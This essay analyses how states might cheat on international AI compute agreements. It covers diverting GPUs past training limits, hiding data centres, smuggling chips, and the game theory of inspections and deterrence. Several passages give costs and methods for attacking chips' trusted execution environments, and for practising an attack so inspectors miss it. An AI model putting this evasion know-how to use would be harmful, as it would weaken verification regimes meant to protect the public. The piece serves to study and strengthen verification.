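| Share diverted | GPUs | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
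| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| All of it | 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |

With a limit of 10^27, the owner would have to combine many sites, because diverting part of one site would take too long to break the rule. With a limit of 10^24, the verifier would need to account for more than 99% of the site's computing. MIRI's draft also sets a limit of 10^23 on further training of an existing model, which 1% of the site's computing would reach in 12 days.

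These times assume that the GPUs always run at full speed. If they averaged 40% of their peak rate, the 116 days would become 289. Newer, faster chips would shorten the times.

Baker and colleagues describe methods for detecting violations that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate in the example, 2,000 GPUs would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise. A diversion of 100 GPUs could therefore break MIRI's limit while staying below the scale these methods are meant to detect.

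Breaking the limit might not gain the state much, however. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Better algorithms now get more out of the same computing, but a state that secretly trained a model with 10^24 operations would probably still be well behind the leading companies of late 2026. The 116 days measure how quickly the state could break the limit, and the value of doing so needs a separate estimate.

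### What the computing would cost to rent

If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, the roughly 278,000 GPU-hours that the 1% diversion uses in 116 days would cost about $830,000. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $26 million. Even $830,000 is hundreds of times the price of the equipment for the TEE.fail attack.

But the owner could have earned that money by renting out the same GPUs for approved work, so the rental price is a better estimate of the cost of diverting them than of the gain. If the site is fully booked, the owner gains only if the prohibited work is worth more than $26 million a year to it. Diverting GPUs that would otherwise be idle costs less.

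The rental price also reflects only permitted computing. Under an agreement, no seller could openly offer a training run above the limit, so a state that wanted one might value it at far more than the rental price of the GPU-hours.

### What companies pay for capacity, and what they lose without it

Spending by AI companies gives some idea of how much extra computing capacity is worth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A leading AI company evidently values capacity enough to pay extra to have it sooner.

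A hidden share of one site would be small by comparison. At $30,000 each, 1,000 GPUs cost $30 million, about one part in 30,000 of Anthropic's commitments. They would add almost nothing to an unrestricted programme of that size, but they would matter more if the agreement stopped everyone else from doing the same work.

Export controls provide evidence of how losing computing capacity affects AI developers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the US tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all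 access to overseas data centres. That access may therefore shorten the gap by about six months.

That is a more useful measure than money for a state worried about falling behind, but it is the value of everything Moonshot uses abroad, which could be far more than 1,000 GPUs. It also comes from a company with competitors to keep up with, whereas a state that cheated on an agreement would have rivals who were holding back, so the same computing might get it further. Companies' spending also doesn't reflect the value of military uses, which may be the main attraction for a state.

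### What a lead might be worth

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to include the strategic value of a lead. The paper models two rival powers that have agreed to pause AI development. Each country's payoff combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. In the main example, a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, in arbitrary units.

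| Situation | Country's payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other side doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other side advances | 0.6 |

A successful secret advance therefore gains a country 0.7 compared with complying. The result depends heavily on the value of control, which can be written as Z. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 20% if one advances. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, and two countries that both pause share control equally. The gain is then

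[0.8 × (1 + Z) − 0.8] − [0.9 × (1 + Z/2) − 0.2] = 0.35Z − 0.7

The gain is 0.7 if Z is 4 and 2.1 if Z is 8. If Z is 2, a secret advance gains nothing, even when the other side never responds. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of these values. The model shows what the gain depends on, but a verifier can't use it to estimate how much a particular government would pay to cheat.

Gan also estimates how quickly a cheating country could overtake a leader that has paused. A country six months behind would need 12 months. If it waited until the pause had lasted two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. These estimates assume that the cheating country secretly runs its whole programme, far more than a tenth of one site.

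Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used, so a project with 1% of the leader's computing would do its own research at 10% of the leader's speed. Ideas spreading from the leader also account for 81% of the follower's progress at first, and in the model this part requires no computing. The follower can therefore get close to the leader's level with few hidden chips, but to go beyond it, the follower needs its own research and so more computing.

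Overtaking may not be enough either. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the beginning of a three-year pause gets ahead of the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. The secret lead is valuable only if the follower can do something important with it before then.

Recent forecasts of AI progress suggest that a six-month lead might be valuable. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast relies mainly on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress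 about twice as fast as it did historically. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, a six-month lead contains about ten months of progress at the old pace, and it would be worth more if the acceleration continued. A state that already had AI able to replace the best researchers could also use hidden GPUs to run copies of it, without a large training run.

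The estimate for Anthropic is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters' dates for the AI researcher also vary by method, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but all of them would fall within the term of a ten-year agreement signed now.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect rapid improvement and take the automation of AI research seriously. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right, a lead of a few months is worth less, and a secret lead is worth even less, because a government could not reorganise its economy or most of its armed forces around a model whose existence it was hiding.

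Some uses need much less reorganisation. A small team could use a secret model to find flaws in another country's computer networks, or to design a better successor. The strategic value of hidden computing therefore depends largely on whether a state has uses like these, which work in secret and bring benefits within months. A verifier can't rule out such uses, so it should allow for a gain far above the rental price, even though nobody can say how far.

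### Other ways to get hidden computing

A state could break a compute agreement without defeating a TEE. Baker and colleagues describe four kinds of violation. The state could lie about what its declared chips are doing, describe prohibited work honestly and hope the verifier overlooks the problem, do undeclared work on declared chips, or use undeclared chips. Forged attestation reports would help it lie about declared chips or hide undeclared work on them, but wouldn't help it use undeclared chips, because no verifier asks those chips for reports.

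Undeclared work on declared chips may not require a forged report either, because the owner could run it beside the approved virtual machine. To catch this, the verifier would have to account for the site's total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests having a data centre show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. Power and network measurements could support the data centre's figures. The verifier could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on the model the owner says is loaded, which the GPU could not finish in time if something else were loaded instead. Under MIRI's limit, the margin for error at the declared site would be about 278,000 GPU-hours out of nearly 28 million over 116 days.

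Hiding a whole data centre gets easier as it gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an outside observer might notice at three sizes, measured in H100s or their equivalent:

| GPUs | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

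In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example could therefore sit in a shipping container instead of the declared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could conceal a larger site by putting it underground or inside a power plant, or by pumping its heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

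Several small sites might also work together. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to check small sites too. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic but sensible when the suspect is a state with years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

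Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest with further work, leaving around a million untraced, enough for 100 sites the size of the declared one. Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a state could leave some out of its first declaration.

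A state could also smuggle chips. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that an Israeli security company found 32 Nvidia chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, through systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a rack of restricted Nvidia chips at a data centre in Shanghai and traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte Technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). The company that had the rack pledged restricted chips for a $14 million loan (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

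The 32 chips would fill only four of the declared site's servers, but such discoveries don't show how many chips remain undiscovered. They do show that restricted chips reach places they are not supposed to, and that lenders there accept them as collateral. Evading an agreement might be harder, because more governments would be tracking chips. It might also be easier for a state that makes its own chips, because it could under-report production instead of smuggling.

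Supporters of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the US and China, are more optimistic. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is plausible while the open projects continue, but Plan A includes a five-year pause, during which a secret project could gain ground just by continuing its work. The remaining 1% is not negligible either, since 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000.

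### The weakest part of a verification scheme

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of detecting forged reports, a 70% chance of detecting undeclared work on declared chips and a 30% chance of detecting a hidden data centre. The state would build the hidden data centre, and the scheme would have a 30% chance of catching it. Better chips that raised the 90% to 99% would leave that chance at 30%.

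Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. A hidden data centre needs its own chips, power and staff, while the declared site already has all three, so a state might accept a higher risk of detection there to save money. It could also split the violation between the two. With 500 GPUs diverted at the declared site and 500 in a hidden one, it would reach 10^25 operations in 116 days, although each half might be too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each part of the scheme at half the overall limit.

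Several checks on the same kind of cheating give a verifier a better chance of detecting it than any one alone. If attestation had a 50% chance of exposing undeclared work on declared chips, and whistleblowers independently had a 30% chance, the state would have a 35% chance (0.5 × 0.7) of escaping both, and the verifier would have a 65% chance of catching it. A flawed TEE can therefore still be worth having if the other checks don't depend on it.

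To the owner of the declared site, an attack on the TEE is worth only its advantage over the next best way of cheating. If the state could easily hide 1,000 GPUs elsewhere, it would have little reason to spend millions on extracting keys. As a verifier gets better at tracking chips and finding hidden sites, the attack becomes more valuable, so the TEE has to withstand a more determined attacker. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as training limits fall, because a smaller violation needs a smaller building. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, the TEE may not be the weakest part of the verification system, even with its current flaws.

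### Leaving the agreement openly

A state can also openly stop complying. It might announce its withdrawal, or turn off its GPUs' confidential mode and refuse to explain. It would then have no reason to forge reports, so it would not need to attack the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

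A state that broke the agreement openly would also get much more computing. Using all 10,000 GPUs, the declared site could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days, compared with 3.2 years using a hidden 1% of them. But the other side would know at once and could restart its own programme. In Gan's example, the state's payoff would then be 1.0, compared with 2.5 for complying and 3.2 for an advance that nobody answers. On those numbers, secrecy adds 2.2 to the payoff of a state that has decided to advance.

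However, an open departure becomes more attractive if the other side is slow to respond. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both sides pause, so after two years each has 16 times as much as it started with. A sudden departure therefore becomes more powerful every year under an agreement that limits how states use their chips but not how many they own. A state might also combine the two approaches by testing new training methods on a few hidden GPUs, then leaving openly once it was ready to use those methods at full scale. Attestation could help expose the testing but not prevent the departure.

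Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A on similar grounds. He argues that monitoring can help show that a state has broken a rule, but doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. That is a fair objection to relying on verification alone. Baker and colleagues list deterrents that might keep a state in the agreement, including sanctions, export controls, the loss of security guarantees and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. An unbreakable TEE would add nothing to these once a state had decided to leave, because the state would no longer be pretending to comply.

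## How much cost and risk would deter cheating

A chip's protection matters only against a state that wants to cheat while keeping the benefits of the agreement. Before attacking its own hardware, that state would compare the possible gain with the cost of the attack and the consequences of discovery. A chip that is cheap to attack may be good enough if cheating carries a serious risk of discovery, but a state may still pay for an expensive attack if the risk is small and the gain is large.

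### An adversary that wants to stay hidden

In cryptography, a covert adversary is a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it or thinks the risk worth running. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study such adversaries in protocols that let parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data, as in an electronic auction. Designers had usually planned for either a "semi-honest" party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it receives, or a "malicious" one, which may do anything. Protocols that guard only against semi-honest parties are efficient but offer weak protection, and those that guard against malicious parties are less efficient. A covert adversary falls between the two. Aumann and Lindell believe that many business, political and diplomatic settings involve covert adversaries.

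Their protocols guarantee that if a cheating strategy would succeed with probability q, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × q, where ε is the deterrence factor.

One of the protocols works much like a spot check. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one of them, chosen at random, before using the last copy for the real work. A single doctored copy escapes only if it is the one left unopened. With ℓ copies, and with each bit of input split into m random pieces as a further safeguard,

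ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 1/2^(m−1))

Three copies and three pieces give ε = 1/2, while ten of each give about 9/10. The amount of data to send grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the better deterrent requires sending a little over three times as much.

Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to AI chips by treating a state under treaty verification as a covert adversary. A cryptographer can prove a value for ε, but nobody can prove one for a GPU in a building that the suspect controls, so the verifier has to estimate the chance of detection from what inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies are likely to notice.

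### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists were working on a similar problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a contest between an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. The inspector looks for a scheme that makes obeying the rules the better choice for that party.

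Suppose that complying is worth nothing either way, and write

- G for the gain from cheating undetected
- L for the loss if caught
- p for the probability of detection
- K for the cost of the attack.

The expected payoff from cheating is then (1 − p) × G − p × L − K. Cheating fails to pay when

K + p × (G + L) ≥ G

G appears beside L because a state that is caught forfeits the gain and also suffers the loss. If the attack costs nothing, the condition becomes p ≥ G/(G + L). Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state under an arms-control treaty, and also applies it to ticket inspections in Munich. If a ticket cost €3 and the fine were €60, dodging the fare would stop saving money once inspectors checked one journey in 20.

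A state might keep its gain even after being caught, though, because the weights of a secretly trained model are easy to copy and hide. Aumann and Lindell give separate definitions for cheaters who keep what they took and cheaters who don't. They compare the first case, where deterrence is weaker, to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. If a state keeps the whole gain, the condition for deterrence is K + p × L ≥ G, which is harder to meet.

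*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, concludes that verification need not be perfect because the probability of detection needed to deter cheating is always below 100%. This is true if a state caught cheating loses what it gained and suffers some further penalty. If it keeps the gain and the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter it.

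### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that secretly using the whole declared site would be worth $10 billion to its owner, and that being caught would cost the owner $50 billion in sanctions, lost trade and the other side's response. The gain is about 38 times the cost of renting 10,000 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour.

| Chance of detection | Attack cost needed to deter | The same cost per GPU |
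|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 5% | $7 billion | $700,000 |
| 10% | $4 billion | $400,000 |
| 15% | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| 16.7% (1/6) | Nothing | Nothing |

Fitting a $1,000 device to each of the 1,250 servers would cost $1.25 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the attack would have to cost 3,200 times as much to deter the owner. Adding $10 million for research, the most that a RAND OC4 operation would spend, brings the attack cost to $11.25 million. At that cost, the required chance of detection falls only from 16.67% to 16.65%.

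Each percentage point added to the chance of detection deters the owner as much as adding $600 million to the cost of the attack, or $60,000 per GPU, twice the GPU's assumed price. A verifier with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on raising the chance of detection than on making chips harder to open, though some features could help with both.

The required probability depends on the ratio between the gain and the loss. With the gain still at $10 billion and a free attack, it changes as follows:

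| Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 67% |
| $10 billion | 50% |
| $50 billion | 17% |
| $100 billion | 9% |

If the hidden computing were worth only its rental price of about $260 million, a 0.5% chance of losing $50 billion would be enough to deter cheating. But its strategic value is very uncertain, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is also very uncertain.

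Negotiators can influence the gain as well as the loss. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of agreement by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning an AI race. An agreement that keeps any possible lead small lowers G. One that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe raises L, because a state that makes the agreement collapse would face that risk again too.

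### Catching the cheat in time

Gan's model of two rival powers gives a higher threshold. In the main example, a country that secretly advances gains 0.7 if the other side never finds out, and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out and restarts its own programme. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

Detection counts only if the other side can still respond. Gan therefore measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month it would produce against a cheating country. The chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). At the start of a pause, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up, so a rate of 0.032 findings a month gives the required 32% chance. The average wait for a finding would be 31 months. Two years later, the weaker country needs only 5.74 months, so the required rate doubles to 0.067. At the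 monitoring costs Gan assumes, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056.

Short violations are even harder to catch in time. A state that diverted 1% of the declared site would take 116 days to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At a rate of 0.032, the verifier would have an 11% chance of detecting the diversion before the training run ended.

Gan also points out that a country can be deterred in theory even when cheating would probably succeed. With a 32% chance of detection, a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would require monitoring that produces 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times what either country would pay for. Governments that fear a single violation could be catastrophic may therefore want much more monitoring than the deterrence condition requires.

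More frequent inspections can reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. Avenhaus analyses a site where the state's gain from a violation grows until a thorough year-end inspection, which always finds it. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty must be at least as large as a full year's gain. One extra inspection during the year halves that penalty if it always finds a violation, and cuts it by a third if it finds one only half the time.

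### Breaking one chip or breaking them all

The total cost of an attack is

K = F + c × n

where F is the fixed cost of developing the method, c is the cost of using it on each chip or server, and n is the number attacked. Some breaks are copyable, which means that once the attacker has one, using it again costs almost nothing. A stolen key would be copyable if the verifier accepted any valid signature, but chip-specific keys force the owner to repeat the theft 1,250 times.

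Separate keys help less if all the chips share a weakness. The owner could run Shen and Qin's attack on every Milan server at once, and a backdoor added during manufacture could also be copied across chips.

The next table applies prices from the attacks described earlier to the whole site and assumes that developing each method costs $10 million. The last two rows leave out some of the labour and are speculative, because nobody has publicly shown that these methods work on such chips.

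| Attack | Number attacked | Cost of each | Total with development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | 1,250 servers | Almost nothing | $10 million |
| Memory interposer | 1,250 servers | $1,000 | $11 million |
| Reading a processor's fuses with an ion beam | 1,250 processors | $12,900, with a replacement processor | $26 million |
| Tapping a GPU's memory | 10,000 GPUs | $150,000, for the five GPUs used up per success | $1.5 billion |

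None of these reaches the $4 billion needed at a 10% chance of detection.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that laboratory attacks by states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. Petrie and Aarne are less definite. They say whether attacks scale depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes.

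Ansari is probably right about taps on GPU memory. If one attempt in five succeeded, the owner would need 50,000 GPUs to get 10,000 working taps. If each attempt took two days, a laboratory with 100 sets of equipment would need 1,000 days. The owner would run short of time and spare GPUs before it ran short of money.

The claim is much weaker for extracting keys from CPUs. At one processor a day per machine, ten ion-beam machines would get through all 1,250 in 125 days. If each machine cost $500,000, they would add $5 million to the bill, which is economically plausible for a prize worth billions. The method might still fail on a modern processor, but the number of processors wouldn't be the reason.

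A large operation is also harder to hide. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees helped make the technical changes that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, and they expect that a state might use hundreds of specialists. If each of 100 people independently had a 0.2% chance of revealing the secret, the chance of exposure would be 18%. That would deter the owner in the worked example, whereas ten people would create a risk of only 2%. The assumption of independence is doubtful in a state that vets its staff and punishes leaks. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

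Having to repeat an attack on every chip therefore deters cheating mainly because it takes more people, chips and time. Ansari comes close to this view by recommending measures that make attacks by states leave evidence inspectors can find later, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

### When a higher cost only changes the method

A state that finds one attack too expensive can cheat in another way. Suppose the owner could either attack its declared chips for $11 million or build a hidden site of the same size for $1 billion, and each option had a 10% chance of being detected. In the worked example, after allowing for the risk, attacking the chips is worth about $4 billion to the owner and the hidden site is worth $3 billion.

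If better chips raised the cost of the attack to $2 billion, the owner would build the hidden site instead. It would be $1 billion worse off but would still cheat. Raising the attack cost to $4 billion would achieve nothing more, because the owner would already have switched to the hidden site when the cost passed $1 billion.

To stop cheating both by attacking the chips and by building a hidden site, the verifier would have to raise the chance of finding the site to 15%. Making the chips more expensive to attack than the site is to build would be worthwhile only then. The verifier therefore has to apply the deterrence condition to each method separately, using that method's cost and risk.

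Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in which a guarded processor on a chip checks what the chip is doing. They consider the system secure enough if the technical difficulty and risk of detection outweigh the benefit of getting round it "for most actors in most circumstances". They expect intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers to help with detection.

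This standard is sensible for a national regulator, which can achieve a lot by deterring nine companies out of ten, but it is too weak for an agreement between two powers, where the only actor that matters may be the one with the most to gain from cheating. Their precedent is also poor. They say the Biological Weapons Convention made covert violations more costly through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

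### What random inspections add

Inspectors can't take apart every chip at the site, but they can choose some at random. If a share f of the chips has been altered, and an inspector who examines an altered chip notices with probability s, then inspecting n chips finds at least one with probability of about

1 − (1 − f × s)^n

Suppose that the owner has altered 1% of its GPUs:

| GPUs inspected | If every alteration shows | If one in ten shows |
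|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |

With the gain and loss in the worked example, inspectors would reach the 16.7% threshold by examining 19 GPUs if they could detect every alteration, or 183 if they could detect one in ten. This is a strong argument for inspections, because examining even a small sample can deter cheating more than an expensive improvement to the chips.

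The right-hand column assumes that each alteration has an independent chance of being detected. But the inspectors may be unsure whether their test works at all. If there is a 10% chance that it detects this kind of attack every time and a 90% chance that it never does, inspecting 300 GPUs gives a 9.5% chance of detection, and inspecting every GPU at the site can't raise that chance above 10%. Using several different tests would help more than repeating one.

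Some attacks leave little evidence. An owner can remove an interposer before an inspection, and copying a key to another computer may leave no mark on the server. Sampling also works poorly against an attack that needs only one chip. If the owner tapped a single GPU to read the verifier's secret tests, inspectors who examined 300 of the 10,000 GPUs would have a 3% chance of picking it.

The owner must not be able to predict which chips inspectors will choose. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them. The owner also controls access to the declared site, so it could delay a visit while its staff removed evidence of cheating. Petrie and Aarne warn that it might also report altered chips as lost or broken. The agreement would have to limit delays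 and count unexplained missing chips against the owner.

A state that wants to cheat can also benefit from counting inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can see how many remain. Once the inspector has used them all, the other side can cheat safely until the period ends. A yearly quota of visits would create this problem unless the inspectors kept one visit in reserve until the last day.

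### False alarms and denials

The deterrence condition assumes that a positive test result proves cheating, but tests can also flag unaltered chips. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered chips, 95% of inspections of 300 unaltered chips would produce at least one false alarm. A perfect test of 300 chips would have the same chance of finding a real alteration if 1% of chips were altered, so the verifier could learn almost nothing from an alarm alone.

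False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If a compliant state faces a false accusation with probability a, and the accusation costs it A, the condition becomes

K + p × (G + L) ≥ G + a × A

Suppose a is 5%. If the other parties punish a false alarm as though it were real, at a cost of $50 billion, the required chance of detection in the worked example rises from 16.7% to 20.8%. If an investigation instead clears the state at a cost of $1 billion, the required chance rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

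Inspectors could follow up each alarm with a different test. If each test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips, and their errors are independent, only one unaltered chip in 10,000 will fail both. An inspection of 300 unaltered chips would then have about a 3% chance of ending in a false accusation. The agreement would need to settle in advance who runs the second test and where, since a state under suspicion has a strong reason to object to the laboratory.

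Stricter tests catch more cheating but raise more false alarms. Avenhaus finds that some cheating remains if an inspector decides case by case whether inspecting is worthwhile, because false alarms make it seem wasteful to inspect a state that is probably innocent. If the inspector instead publicly commits to always inspecting, with a test just strict enough that cheating no longer benefits the state, the state complies.

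A guilty state can exploit the same uncertainty by blaming a fault. Large GPU clusters break down often enough to make this believable. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. If the state could convincingly blame faults for half of the findings against it and keep its gain each time, the verifier would need a 1/3 chance of detecting cheating to deter it as much as a 1/6 chance would if the state had no such excuse.

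*Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's work with a protocol that gives a party who detects cheating a certificate to prove it to outsiders, which makes the cheating harder to deny. The certificate doesn't reveal the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. *Calling Out Cheaters* argues that public exposure is so much worse for a cheater than private detection that a smaller chance of exposure would be enough to deter cheating.

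The nearest equivalent at the declared site might be a pair of signed reports that can't both be true, such as two from the same chip at the same moment about different software. But this would prove the owner's guilt only if nobody else could have obtained the chip's signing key. An owner might claim that a rival or the chip's vendor had forged one of the reports, and that would be hard to dismiss when keys are as easy to steal as Intel's. The owner would find it harder to explain cuts in a chip's package.

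### Practising in private

A covert attack should be riskier than one in a university laboratory, because the adversary has to succeed without a visible mistake. The owner can reduce this risk by buying the same servers, setting up a copy of the site and practising until the attack works reliably and leaves few traces.

Suppose half of the altered GPUs show signs of tampering at first. If 1% of the GPUs are altered and 300 are inspected, the chance of detection is 78%. If practice reduces the share of altered GPUs that show signs to one in 100, the chance falls to 3%. Ruining 50 GPUs while practicing would cost $1.5 million, which is trivial compared with the $10 billion gain.

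A verifier that bases its estimates on published experiments may therefore overestimate the risk to a well-prepared owner. Petrie and Aarne also warn that states may help design and make the hardware. A state might steer the design of a protective enclosure to make it weak against one kind of laser attack, and so have its method ready before the first chip arrived.

The owner can practice opening a server, but it can't know in advance which servers the inspectors will choose, whether an engineer will talk, or what a foreign intelligence agency has already learned. A verifier could keep some of its tests secret or add new ones later. It could also store removed chips for years and examine them with better instruments, so the owner would have to worry about methods that don't exist yet. Storing chips would deter cheating best if the penalty for an old violation were still severe.

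### Leaders who discount the punishment

Deterrence depends on the loss a leader expects to suffer. If sanctions worth $50 billion would arrive five years after the decision to cheat, a leader who discounts future losses by 20% a year treats them as a loss of about $16 billion. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then more than doubles, to 38%. If the sanctions would come without delay but the leader sees only a one-in-five chance that the other parties would impose them, the expected loss is $10 billion and the required chance of detection rises to 50%.

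Such doubts may be justified, since punishing a cheat can hurt the country that does it. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a rival's secret advance restarts its own programme only if that is better than waiting. In the main example, restarting brings a benefit of 1.2 and a loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. If strategic control is worth less, the threat may not be credible. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating is worthwhile once the value of control exceeds 2, but responding is worthwhile only once it exceeds about 2.7. Between those values, a country could gain from a secret advance even if the other side were certain to notice, because the other side would not respond.

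Heavier penalties can also lead to fewer inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in games where inspections are costly and the inspector can choose whether to carry them out. In these games, the amount of cheating depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more strongly than the theory predicts. This is mildly encouraging for deterrence, although participants in an experiment risk much less than a government and have no military advisers.

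Committing in advance could partly solve both problems. The parties could fix the number of inspections in the agreement and pay for them from a common fund, so that no government could save money by inspecting less. They could also agree on sanctions that begin automatically after a confirmed finding of cheating, unless a majority votes to stop them. A leader who expected to leave office before sanctions began, or who thought the country's survival was at stake, might still cheat.

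### AI and the cost of finding flaws

The fixed cost of an attack has so far been mostly experts' time, and AI is making some of that work much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the testers had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, but a state running its own model could do the same.

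Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to attacks on a chip's security processor than tests on company networks are, because some of its tests involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard tasks, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A state could now expect AI to do a growing share of the reverse engineering behind attacks like Shen and Qin's.

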